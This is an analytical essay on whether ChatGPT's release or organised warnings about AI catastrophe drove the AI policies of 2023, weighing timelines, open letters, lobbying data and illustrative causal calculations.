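# Did ChatGPT or Warnings of Catastrophe Drive the AI Policies of 2023?

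## The events of 2023 and why their causes are hard to separate

In 2023 artificial intelligence became a top-level political issue. Specialist ministries and committees had mostly handled it until then, although governments had written AI strategies and the European Commission had proposed an AI law in April 2021. On 30 November 2022, the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Within a year, China had introduced rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound), an Italian regulator had temporarily forced ChatGPT out of the country, the American president had signed an executive order on AI, and 28 countries had agreed on a declaration about the risks of the most capable models.

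Before most of these acts, millions of people had seen for themselves what AI could do, and scientists, campaigners and company heads had warned publicly that advanced AI might end in catastrophe, some of them naming human extinction. Looking back at the year, TIME credited rapid technical progress and dire warnings together with provoking a reaction in the world's capitals. That is probably true, but it leaves open how much each contributed, and the warnings owed much of their audience to ChatGPT.

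Some observers think the technology alone was enough to prompt the AI policies of 2023. Others think the warnings decided what governments did. A third view is that ChatGPT opened a short period in which officials could push through proposals they already had. The answer matters for judging what campaigners can expect to achieve and what governments are likely to do after the next jump in AI. Whether the warnings were correct is a separate question, because a warning's accuracy doesn't determine whether a parliament acts on it.

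### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, which anyone could use free of charge during what OpenAI (2022) called a research preview.
- December 2022: The AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised the British government, urged rapid work on the policy implications of foundation models, meaning large models that can serve many different tasks.
- January 2023: ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users, and Microsoft announced another multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, as Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported for Reuters.
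- 14 March: OpenAI released GPT-4. By the company's figures, which Fortune (2023) reported on the day, the new model scored among the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth.
- 22 March: This is the printed date of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the open letter usually known as the pause letter. Press coverage began a week later. On 29 March Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.
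- 30 March: Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, set out the grounds.
- 11 April: China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for generative AI, according to the law firm Ashurst.
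- 24 April: Britain put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, a body that ministers had first announced in March. The UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* gives the reasons.
- 24 May: The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The official record, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed.
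- 30 May: Hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement on extinction, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made public.
- 7 June: Sunak announced that Britain would hold the first global summit on AI safety that autumn, in the UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*.
- June: The EU's AI Act, two years old as a proposal, entered its last stage of negotiation, and Chuck Schumer, majority leader in the US Senate, announced a push for comprehensive AI legislation.
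- July: China issued its final rules, in force from 15 August. The Library of Congress (2023), in its bulletin *China*, dates them to the 10th; Ashurst has the 13th.
- 7 September: British ministers renamed their taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, as they told the UK Parliament in a written statement. "Frontier AI" was by then the official term for the most capable general-purpose models.
- 30 October: President Joe Biden signed a 63-page executive order on AI.
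- 1 November: On the first day of the summit at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. The United States and China both took part, as the UK Government (2023) announced.

European negotiators reached their deal on the AI Act on 8 December, five weeks after Bletchley.

### What the two letters asked for

Signatories of the pause letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way outsiders could verify, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. They also wanted, at a minimum, new regulators for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

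The Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for a narrower pause than its reputation suggests. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the institute did not want to halt AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market, and that the pause concerned only a "very small pool of actors". But the letter raised a broad range of fears. A single paragraph covered propaganda, job losses, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control over civilisation. The word "extinction" does not appear in the text, although two titles in the footnotes contain the word "existential".

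By contrast, the statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, addressed only extinction. Its signatories agreed, in 22 words, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". They did not propose a pause, a regulator or a test. The statement drew its force from its signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign.

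Evidence of influence would look different for the two documents. The pause letter listed specific proposals, which can be compared with later laws one by one. No government imposed the pause itself. The extinction statement made no policy proposals and only ranked the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its influence, if any, should show in what ministers talked about and whose advice they took.

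### Naming the causes

The first cause is the capability shock, meaning the public's sudden realisation, from November 2022, of what AI could do. ChatGPT set it off and GPT-4 reinforced it. Most of ChatGPT's ability had existed for months before its release, because OpenAI made it by further training a model from its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. The change in November was that anybody could type a question and get an answer for free. GPT-4 fits this pattern less well, because the model itself was much better at hard tasks.

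The shock brought money and competition. This report uses "commercial salience" to mean the political weight that AI gained from its users, investment, company valuations and rivalry between firms and states. According to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), a note from an American technology policy think tank, ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December 2022. In January, Hu reported, about 13 million people visited it on an average day, more than double the December level. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with about nine months for TikTok and two and a half years for Instagram.

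A government that reacts to such figures may not make rules at all. British ministers, for example, justified their taskforce of April 2023 mostly by citing growth, "sovereign" national capability and a forecast that this kind of AI would raise world output by 7 per cent over a decade. The safety they had in mind was largely the kind that makes businesses and the public willing to adopt a product.

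The third term, catastrophic-risk advocacy, covers organised effort to persuade the public or governments that AI could cause mass death, loss of human control or extinction. The extinction-risk argument, that advanced AI could end humanity, is one claim within it. Complaints about fraud, bias, lost jobs or privacy fall outside both, even where the same people make them, as the Future of Life Institute's staff did. An example of organised effort is the Center for AI Safety, which lists advocacy as part of its mission, alongside research and training new researchers. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers' announcement, expressed the hope of moving extinction risk "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice in politics without losing their standing. This is evidence of an attempt to change what governments would discuss, but not of whether it worked.

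### How the causes feed one another

The capability shock could have led to government policy by two routes. In the direct one, ministers try the chatbot, voters worry about homework and scams, companies lobby for subsidies or rules, and governments act. In the indirect one, the shock leads to louder warnings, which then lead to policy. The first step of the indirect route is hard to deny. A request to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 only made sense once GPT-4 existed, and the Center for AI Safety supported its statement with a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought that AI threatened humanity's future. People disagree about the second step, from warnings to policy.

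If the warnings affected policy, they were a mediator, a step through which the shock of ChatGPT's release had part of its effect. If they did not, the shock was still a common cause of both, and warnings and policy would occur together even if neither affected the other. A cold winter raises coat sales and heating bills in the same way. In either case, warnings and policy would rise together after November 2022, so a chart of that rise doesn't show whether the warnings affected policy.

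The advocates' earlier work is another possible cause, and it predates ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute dates from 2014. The pause letter cites twelve works to support its claim that advanced AI poses profound risks, and eleven of them came out before ChatGPT, including books by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. For its claim that AI was now becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, the letter cites two papers, both from March 2023 and both about GPT-4. The letter thus used new evidence to press an argument that already existed. This makes it hard to treat the warnings as merely a reaction to ChatGPT, but if they were an independent force, it is hard to explain why they got so much less of a hearing in 2021.

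Fear of AI also helped create the company that built ChatGPT. Elon Musk and Sam Altman had both said publicly that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence before they helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly to steer the technology in a safer direction. If nobody had worried about AI risk, OpenAI might not have existed, and ChatGPT might have come later or from someone else. In 2023, Musk signed the pause letter and Altman signed the extinction statement. The people developing AI and the people warning about it overlapped at lower levels too. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, signed the pause letter while she was a research scientist at DeepMind.

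A counterfactual is what would have happened had one cause been absent and everything before it stayed the same, so it needs a starting date. "No warnings" can mean that nobody organised letters, statements or briefings about catastrophe from late 2022 onwards, while OpenAI, the older books and ChatGPT remain in place. A starting date of 2014 would make it a different question, which no one could answer because too much history would be removed.

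Three quantities come out of the diagram, and arguments about 2023 often slide between them.

The total effect of the shock is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, including the effect of any louder warnings it set off. Its direct effect is the part that would have remained if the shock had happened but the warnings had stayed as quiet as they would have been without it. The word "direct" is slightly misleading, because this part still includes the shock's influence through commercial salience and excludes only its influence through the warnings. The added effect of advocacy is the further change caused by people organising warnings, given that the shock had happened.

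The claim that there would have been no summit without ChatGPT is about ChatGPT's total effect. It is compatible with the claim that the summit would have been about productivity without the campaigners, which is about the added effect of advocacy.

### A worked example with invented probabilities

The following made-up numbers represent the chance that a typical government would have adopted a policy by the end of 2023 under each of four conditions. Nobody has measured these chances.

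| Policy | Neither cause | Warnings only | Shock only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some rule on chatbots | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| A state body testing for catastrophic risk | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

With both causes present, the rule on chatbots has a 0.88 chance of being adopted. Without the warnings, the chance falls by 0.03, to 0.85. Without the shock, it falls by 0.56, to 0.32. In this example the rule was due almost entirely to the technology, and a historian's explanation would lose very little by leaving out the campaigners.

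For the testing body, by contrast, removing the warnings lowers the chance from 0.70 to 0.20, a loss of 0.50, and removing the shock lowers it from 0.70 to 0.05, a loss of 0.65. The two losses add up to 1.15, although having both causes rather than neither raises the chance by only 0.68.

The losses from removing each cause add up to 1.15, more than the total rise of 0.68, because the sum counts the causes' joint effect twice. From a starting chance of 0.02, the shock alone adds 0.18 and the warnings alone add 0.03, for a combined 0.21. The other 0.47 of the rise appears only when both causes are present, so removing either one eliminates all of it. Both are needed because a frightened official makes no progress without a visible technology to point to, and an official who is impressed by the technology but has not been warned makes a different policy.

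The Shapley value, a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a joint gain among players, can give each cause a share so that the shares add up to the total effect. Each cause's share is the average of what it adds across every possible order in which the causes could arrive. If the shock comes first, it adds 0.18 and the warnings then add 0.50. If the warnings come first, they add 0.03 and the shock then adds 0.65.

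Shock: (0.18 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.415

Warnings: (0.03 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.265

The two shares sum to 0.68, as they should. Averaging over the orders suits this history because the two causes have no agreed order. ChatGPT came after the advocates' organisations but before the letters.

The split shares credit even-handedly by dividing the joint 0.47 equally. It does not measure the effect of removing the warnings, which the table gives as a fall of 0.50, nearly twice their Shapley share of 0.265. Nor does that share mean that the warnings produced about 39 per cent of any actual testing body, as one of two bricklayers might lay 39 per cent of a wall. The shares also depend on how the causes are counted, and counting ChatGPT and GPT-4 as two separate players can change them even though the events are the same.

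The table's "warnings only" case is also hard to picture, because it assumes a campaign as loud as the real one in 2023 but without ChatGPT. If the warnings would instead have had no effect without the shock, then removing the shock lowers the probability of the testing body from 0.70 to 0.02, a total effect of 0.68. Of that, 0.18 is the shock's direct effect and 0.50 comes through the warnings. But 0.50 is also the added effect of advocacy, so people who credit ChatGPT and people who credit the campaigners can each correctly claim the same 0.50.

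The opposite pattern is also possible. In overdetermination, either of two causes would have produced the outcome alone. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a ministerial speech about AI had a 0.10 chance of happening with neither the warnings nor the shock, and a 0.95 chance with either or both. Removing one cause leaves the chance at 0.95, but removing both lowers it to 0.10. Anyone who asks only whether the speech would have happened without the warnings, and then whether it would have happened without the shock, will wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

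### Testing a claim about a single decision

The invented numbers in the table illustrate the question, but they can't show which row a real policy resembles. Too few governments acted, and too close together, for statistics to settle much, so much of the analysis relies on process tracing, which means examining a single case for evidence of the steps that should lie between the cause and the outcome. The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how likely one was to find it if the explanation is true and how likely if the explanation is false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the factor by which the evidence should change the odds that the explanation is true. Political scientists have names for the typical combinations of these two probabilities.

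A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to remain plausible, although passing adds little support. If the extinction statement brought extinction risk into Downing Street, then Downing Street should not have been discussing the subject earlier. That explanation fails the test, because the UK Government published its note on "existential threats" on 24 May, six days before the statement came out. The wider campaign may still have introduced the idea, since the three chief executives whom Sunak met on 24 May all signed the statement the following week and may have already given him the warning in person.

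Finding a smoking gun, by contrast, goes far to confirm an explanation, because such evidence would be very unlikely if the explanation were false, but failing to find one means little. Suppose that a memo crediting the warnings would turn up in 20 per cent of cases where the warnings mattered and 1 per cent of cases where they did not. Finding the memo would multiply the odds that they mattered by 20, while not finding it would lower the odds by only about a fifth. The closest thing to such a memo in the public record is the UK Government's announcement of 7 June, which said that dozens of leading experts had "last week" compared the danger from AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons. Ministers had clearly noticed the experts' statement and thought it worth using.

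The warnings are only a possible cause of the summit. In the same text, ministers also cited the speed of technical progress, the G7 leaders' talks at Hiroshima in May, and the value of the AI industry to Britain. Governments pick reasons for an announcement after they have made the decision, sometimes long after, and eight days is a short time to conceive of a world summit. A dated internal note proposing the summit because of the warnings would be much stronger evidence, but it would show only that the warnings contributed, not that they would have been enough without ChatGPT.

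Campaigners' own reports of success deserve more suspicion. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its answers of 31 March that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, had already "leveraged" the letter to press its member states for faster progress on AI ethics. That may well be true, but an organisation that depends on having influence would be inclined to believe it had some whether or not it did.

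Most evidence is weaker still. A "straw in the wind" slightly favors one explanation but can't settle the question, because it would appear fairly often under either. For example, in those same answers the institute suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computation. In December, TIME reported, EU negotiators agreed to put extra duties on models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. This resemblance is slightly more likely if the campaign influenced the drafters. But the institute had also said that most researchers considered computation a good proxy for a model's power, so a drafter who had never read the letter could have learned of the same measure from an engineer.

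The order of events is the least useful evidence here, though people turn to it first. Every government act on the list from 30 March onwards came after the pause letter reached the press, but also after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the sequence fits both causes equally well.

Italy's order against ChatGPT came one day after the letter made the news, but the timing alone does not show that the letter caused it. According to Liguori and Foco, the authority opened its inquiry after months of heavy media coverage of ChatGPT and a recent data breach that had exposed users' personal data and chat queries. It objected that OpenAI had not told people what it did with their data, had no proper legal basis for using the data in training, produced inaccurate statements about individuals, and had no means of checking that users were at least 13. These objections all rested on existing European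 privacy law, and none concerned loss of control, extinction or a pause in training. The letter could still have hurried an official along, but the grounds of the order can be explained without it.

The Chinese rules came out in draft thirteen days after the letter reached the press, and their content suggests even more clearly that the letter did not prompt them. According to the Library of Congress, they apply to services that generate content for the public in mainland China, and they require a security assessment where a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. They also build on China's existing requirements for registering algorithms. They do not cover development that offers no service to the public, so a laboratory that kept its model private could train one far larger than GPT-4 without falling under them, even though the signatories of the pause letter wanted to stop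 such training.

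## The view that the capability shock was enough

Officials in Rome and Beijing had reasons to act on chatbots that were unrelated to the pause letter, and perhaps most governments did too. Matthew Barnett (2023), an AI researcher, argued something close to this in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, published on 1 November, the day the Bletchley summit opened. He was writing for people who already worked on AI risk. Many of them were effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and he thought they had misjudged how the rest of society would behave.

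### Barnett's argument

He listed the year's events: Biden's executive order, the British summit, a congressional hearing on AI risk, talk of imminent legislation, heavy press coverage, the pause letter and the extinction statement. All of them came while AI was still "relatively harmless" and had barely affected the economy, so it had not taken a disaster to prompt them. Because they closely followed advances in language models, he inferred that the models were the main cause, and not "any special push from EAs" (effective altruists). He expected governments that had done this much about a fairly harmless technology to do more as it grew more powerful, and thought substantial regulation would probably come "by default".

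He expected the trend to hold for three reasons. People think ahead and often listen to well-informed experts. Capabilities grow noticeably over years, which leaves time to study each model and demonstrate how it fails. And people naturally care about AI not killing everyone. He worried about bad regulation, and gave the example of the American copyright act of 1998, which passed with strong support from both parties and made it a crime to bypass a digital lock even for uses that infringed no copyright. He therefore wanted advocates to work on the quality of the rules and was sceptical of broad public campaigning.

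Barnett's argument only partly fits the question of what moved governments. He was asking whether society would respond to AI risk, so a letter from worried scientists counts as part of the response. But if the question is why ministers acted, the letter is a possible cause and can't also be counted as an effect. His first reason has the same problem, because a warning would work by getting governments to listen to experts. And Geoffrey Hinton could have had a large influence on a policy even if effective altruists had none.

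### The expectation that nobody would react

Barnett was arguing against what he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, had made a famous case for it in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The essay opens with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted to the smoke or reported it. Students on their own responded 75 per cent of the time, and students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference only 10 per cent. Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but once it rings everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing.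 For artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work, he expected many warning signs but none that would work like a fire alarm, because people could always argue about what each advance meant.

Barnett read this as part of a wider view in which AI has no large visible effects until it is about to take over. He cited a 2011 debate in which Yudkowsky imagined a small team building the decisive system in a basement, and a 2013 essay predicting that the public would see no difference between the latest breakthrough and a computer's old victory over Garry Kasparov at chess. The reception of ChatGPT counted against the 2013 prediction. It is less clear that 2023 refuted the fire alarm thesis, which was about everyone knowing that AGI was near, because governments acted without agreeing that it was.

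The smoke experiment also suggests that the warnings mattered more than Barnett allowed. Smoke alone did not get most of the groups to act. If ChatGPT was the smoke, the extinction statement was closer to an alarm. It gave officials little new information about AI, but because of who had signed it, a minister could talk about extinction without looking like a crank.

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, the philosopher Stefan Schubert (2016) had already named the error Barnett thought he saw. He called it sleepwalk bias, the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster. Schubert thought it arose partly because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and partly because forecasters don't clearly separate predictions from warnings. For example, someone who says computers will crash at the turn of the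 millennium may only mean that they will crash unless programmers fix them.

Barnett found the bias in a story by the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn, in which a virus designed with AI kills about a thousand people and the public forgets it as quickly as it would forget an oil spill. Schubert had objected that people understand oil spills, but an accident with a new technology that gets stronger every year would make them fear the next one.

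But Schubert expected people to sleepwalk into a catastrophe if it arrives too fast, is hard to observe, matters too little to voters, can be prevented only if rivals cooperate, or is technically harder to prevent than it looked. He listed AGI as a possible example of one that is hard to observe. ChatGPT plainly made AI easier to observe and more important to voters, which helps Barnett's case.

Another of Schubert's points counts against the view that the capability shock was enough. A prediction of disaster can defeat itself by frightening people into preventing the disaster. People who expected governments to ignore AI had good reason to organise letters and briefings, and if the letters worked, their own actions made their forecast wrong.

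### What the failed forecasts show

Barnett quoted several observers who admitted they were surprised. Aaron Bergman asked whether he was crazy to think that, seen from five years earlier, a federal response at least as good as Biden's order had about a 1 per cent chance, "relative to AI progress". David Manheim said he felt the same way. Peter Wildeford said AI was moving faster than expected and the policy response was much better than expected. Schubert commented that people this surprised must have had seriously wrong models.

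A forecaster in 2018 who thought a strong government response was unlikely could have been wrong about the technology or about governments, and the difference matters. Leaving aside the small chance of a strong response without a capability shock, the forecast was the chance of a shock by 2023 multiplied by the chance that governments would respond strongly to one. With invented numbers, one forecaster might have put these at 5% and 20%, and another at 50% and 2%, and both would have arrived at 1%. The first mostly misjudged the technology and has little to learn about governments, while the second badly misjudged governments. Bergman's phrase "relative to AI progress" puts him closer to the second.

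She may have expected ministers to ignore a computer that could hold a conversation, or she may have thought they would act only if somebody persuaded them, and that nobody would manage it. In the second case, a successful campaign would prove her wrong just as a spontaneous reaction would. The surprise of 2023 is therefore good evidence that governments were easier to move than these observers believed, but it does almost nothing to establish what moved them.

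### The commercial version

Money and competition strengthen the case that the capability shock was enough. ChatGPT's early growth was exceptional, although *How popular is ChatGPT?* (AI Impacts) found that Pokémon GO had grown faster. By April 2025, Sam Altman was saying that about a tenth of the world used OpenAI's systems a lot, which Fortune (2025) put at about 800 million people. A product used that widely creates work for privacy regulators, schools and the police even without warnings of extinction.

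Company valuations rose as quickly. According to the Center for AI Policy's *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety*, OpenAI's value tripled to $80 billion in less than ten months, while the chipmaker Nvidia's nearly tripled to $1.2 trillion. Gains this large leave some others worse off, and they seek protection. The American record industry's trade group paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, largely over copyright. So much money can also give companies a reason to accept rules, because customers avoid products they hear are dangerous, and one firm's scandal can damage the whole industry. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, gave this as the reason China regulates AI more extensively than the United States.

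Rivalry between countries can lead governments to intervene more or to regulate less. A government afraid of falling behind may subsidise computing power or restrict the sale of chips, but it may also remove rules. In 2025, American supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that the country would lose the race to China without it, but Congress rejected the ban.

Lobbying records give the best measure of commercial interest over time. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted everyone who reported lobbying the US federal government on AI, self-driving vehicles or data centres. They did the count for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants AI regulated.

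| Year | Lobbyists reporting AI issues | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% |

Their count of clients rose from just over 300 in 2022 to more than 1,000 in 2025. Other researchers used different search terms and got different totals, but found the same sudden rise. Henshall (2024), in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, reported 158 organisations in 2022 and 451 in 2023. Cheng and Tanglis (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, found that the number of clients rose from 272 to 566 after four flat years.

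Lobbying spending follows the same pattern. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbying firms earned almost $420 million from AI work between 2019 and 2025, nearly $300 million of it after the start of 2023. That is roughly $30 million a year before 2023 and $100 million a year since. These totals overstate the spending on AI, because firms don't have to report how much of a fee was for AI when a filing covers several issues. OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $380,000 in 2023, by the Center for AI Policy's figures, to nearly $3 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

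Few of these lobbyists were probably hired to talk about catastrophe. Corporations and their trade groups employed 85 per cent of the AI lobbyists that Cheng and Tanglis counted for 2023, but technology companies employed only about 20 per cent. Banks, carmakers, hospitals and universities also had AI lobbyists. "The ChatGPT moment was real for a lot of folks," one lobbyist told Bloomberg Government, adding that every sector wanted government contracts or an advantage in the market.

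The lobbying boom, though, has two problems as an explanation of policy. First, lobbying responds to policy as well as causing it. The number of lobbyists hired to work on the White House rose from 323 in the first quarter of 2023 to 931 in the fourth, and Cheng and Tanglis attribute the growth in lobbying partly to Biden's order itself. Second, many lobbyists want the government not to act. In ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, lawmakers and lobbyists pointed to the lack of AI legislation as a sign that the industry's campaign had succeeded. Commercial salience explains very well why AI filled the agenda in Washington, but much less well what the government would then do.

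### What the timing can show

Campaigners had warned about AI for years before ChatGPT without getting anything like the response of 2023. That is decent evidence that the shock had a large total effect, and Barnett seems right about this. But regulation would have come without the campaigners only if the shock also had a large direct effect, one that didn't depend on their warnings. The timing can't establish that, because the policies would have followed ChatGPT in much the same months even if it had moved governments only by making the warnings newsworthy.

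The claim that there was no special push is also hard to reconcile with the pause letter and the extinction statement, both published that spring. Several of Barnett's readers replied that the policies had taken a huge amount of organised effort.

A better test would compare places with similar technology but different warnings. If the shock was enough, governments should have acted even where few people campaigned about catastrophe, and China is the obvious case. Officials reacting to what they could see would also have written rules about leaked data, deepfakes, scams, copyright and false statements about real people. The White House already had a model for such rules in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a consumer protection framework. Tests for whether a model might escape human control would be surprising on this view, since no chatbot had done so.

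A reader's account of the Bletchley summit, posted under Barnett's essay, only partly supports this view. Participants hardly discussed agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, perhaps because the agents of 2023 were still mediocre and hard to take seriously. Regulators had similarly failed to imagine what GPT-3 implied until they saw ChatGPT. Both cases suggest that people worry only about what they have seen. But the summit's participants also talked a good deal about the scaling of models, and the danger from bigger models was no more visible than the danger from agents.

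### Barnett's forecast and the position in late 2026

If capability drives regulation, rules should tighten as AI improves. Barnett gave a 60 to 90 per cent chance that the United States would adopt AI safety regulations with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models before 2035, and a 75 to 94 per cent chance if AI transformed the world before then. Testers might run a model in a simulated environment, question it while it was "drunk" from changes to its internal weights, or check its answers with a separate lie detector.

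The forecast still has eight years to run, but at the federal level the trend behind it has reversed. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in 2025, although the Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* expected him to restore parts of it. Tanglis and O'Grady wrote in early 2026 that Congress had not regulated AI in any meaningful way, and by early December it had still passed no law on the most capable models. States have passed AI laws, which the White House has tried to override. Over the same period, AI became far more capable and far more widely used. *AI Regulation is Coming*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, has been more accurate so far. It forecast a patchwork of executive actions and no broad national law for the next few years, reasoning that the United States usually regulates this way.

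Forecasters have not abandoned Barnett's prediction. Mantic's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* listed a question in nearly his words at 82 per cent. Forecasters were less confident about the more demanding question in Metaculus' *Will global-catastrophic-risk-focused evaluation of certain AI systems by accredited bodies become mandatory*, where 34 of them gave a 45 per cent chance of this happening in the United States before 2035.

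Neither number shows what would have happened without the campaigners. One reader objected at the time that Barnett's question was about the actual future, in which people worried about extinction would be lobbying throughout. Barnett answered that forecasting a world without them had little value, since they would almost certainly intervene. That is reasonable for someone deciding what to work on, but it means that even a correct forecast could not show that the regulation would have come without their lobbying.

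## The view that advocacy decided what governments did

The people most convinced that campaigners changed policy in 2023 were the campaigners and the critics who thought the change was a disaster. The campaigners credit their years of patient work. The critics blame a rich, close-knit network that, they say, talked governments into fearing imaginary dangers. Both groups disagree with Barnett, who thought governments would have acted even without the campaigning.

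### The campaigners' version

The readers who told Barnett that the policies did not "just happen" credited people in AI safety with much of the work. One thought the world would be in a very different position without them and drew the opposite lesson from Barnett's, that supporters of organised effort should do more of it because it seemed to work. Another added that these supporters would need more help once opponents of regulation began to lobby harder.

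A third reader made a narrower claim that is easier to check. China and the EU had started to regulate AI before fear of extinction was widespread, so governments were clearly willing to do some regulating without it. But key provisions of Biden's order looked "acutely influenced" by that fear, the reader argued, and without the campaigners the order would have resembled the White House's consumer-protection Blueprint of 2022. This seems to me the most defensible form of the advocacy view, because it attributes part of the content of regulation to advocacy, but not the existence of regulation.

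Barnett stressed in his replies that his main target was public advocacy, so the two sides partly disagree about which advocates deserve credit. The researchers who had spent years briefing officials might still have been there without the pause letter.

Ulrik Horn, commenting on a copy of *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* on a forum for effective altruists, offered as evidence a think-tank ranking that placed the Future of Life Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute above Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, on AI. Siebe Rozendal replied that he wouldn't rely on the ranking, because it drew on a huge pool of think tanks, journalists, donors and policymakers, and some little-known institutes had also ranked near the top. But he agreed with Horn's broader point. He thought effective altruists had done the "leg work" that made the danger credible, and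 that this made it easy for Bengio and Hinton to read the arguments and speak openly, though he offered no testimony from either man.

### The critics' version

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, described the same events as a takeover of the AI industry, media coverage and regulation by the idea of existential risk from AI. In Techdirt's *2023*, a review of the year, she traced nearly 90 per cent of the Future of Life Institute's funds to Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker aligned with effective altruism, provided more than 90 per cent of the Center for AI Safety's funds. Effective altruist funders had put half a billion dollars into work on that risk since 2014.

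Her evidence is much better on the media than on regulation. She showed that both open letters got heavy coverage and that newspapers then ran many predictions of doom. On policy, she mainly pointed out that advocates were invited to speak to lawmakers. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute took part in a Senate forum on AI, and Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, proposed a global "kill switch" at the House of Lords. She also gave the technology a large part in her chronology, placing the turning point in February 2023, when a New York Times columnist published his disturbing conversation with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, some weeks before the pause letter.

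Half a billion dollars over about ten years is roughly $50 million a year, and that covered research as well as advocacy. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. If the network had more influence than these companies, it needed some advantage other than money.

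Brendan Bordelon (2023), in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had effectively created in 2022. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

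Politico also listed Open Philanthropy's grants to organisations that advised Washington or tried to influence it. The recipients included RAND, one of the country's oldest think tanks, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

| Recipient | Grant | Date |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | $55 million | Before its launch in 2019 |
| CSET | $42 million | 2021 |
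| Horizon's first fellows | Nearly $3 million | 2022 |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Late 2022 |
| RAND, for AI risks | $5.5 million | April 2023 |
| RAND, for biosecurity | $10 million | May 2023 |

About four-fifths of this money went to CSET, all of it before ChatGPT came out. The network was therefore not a reaction to ChatGPT. This supports both the campaigners' account and the critics'.

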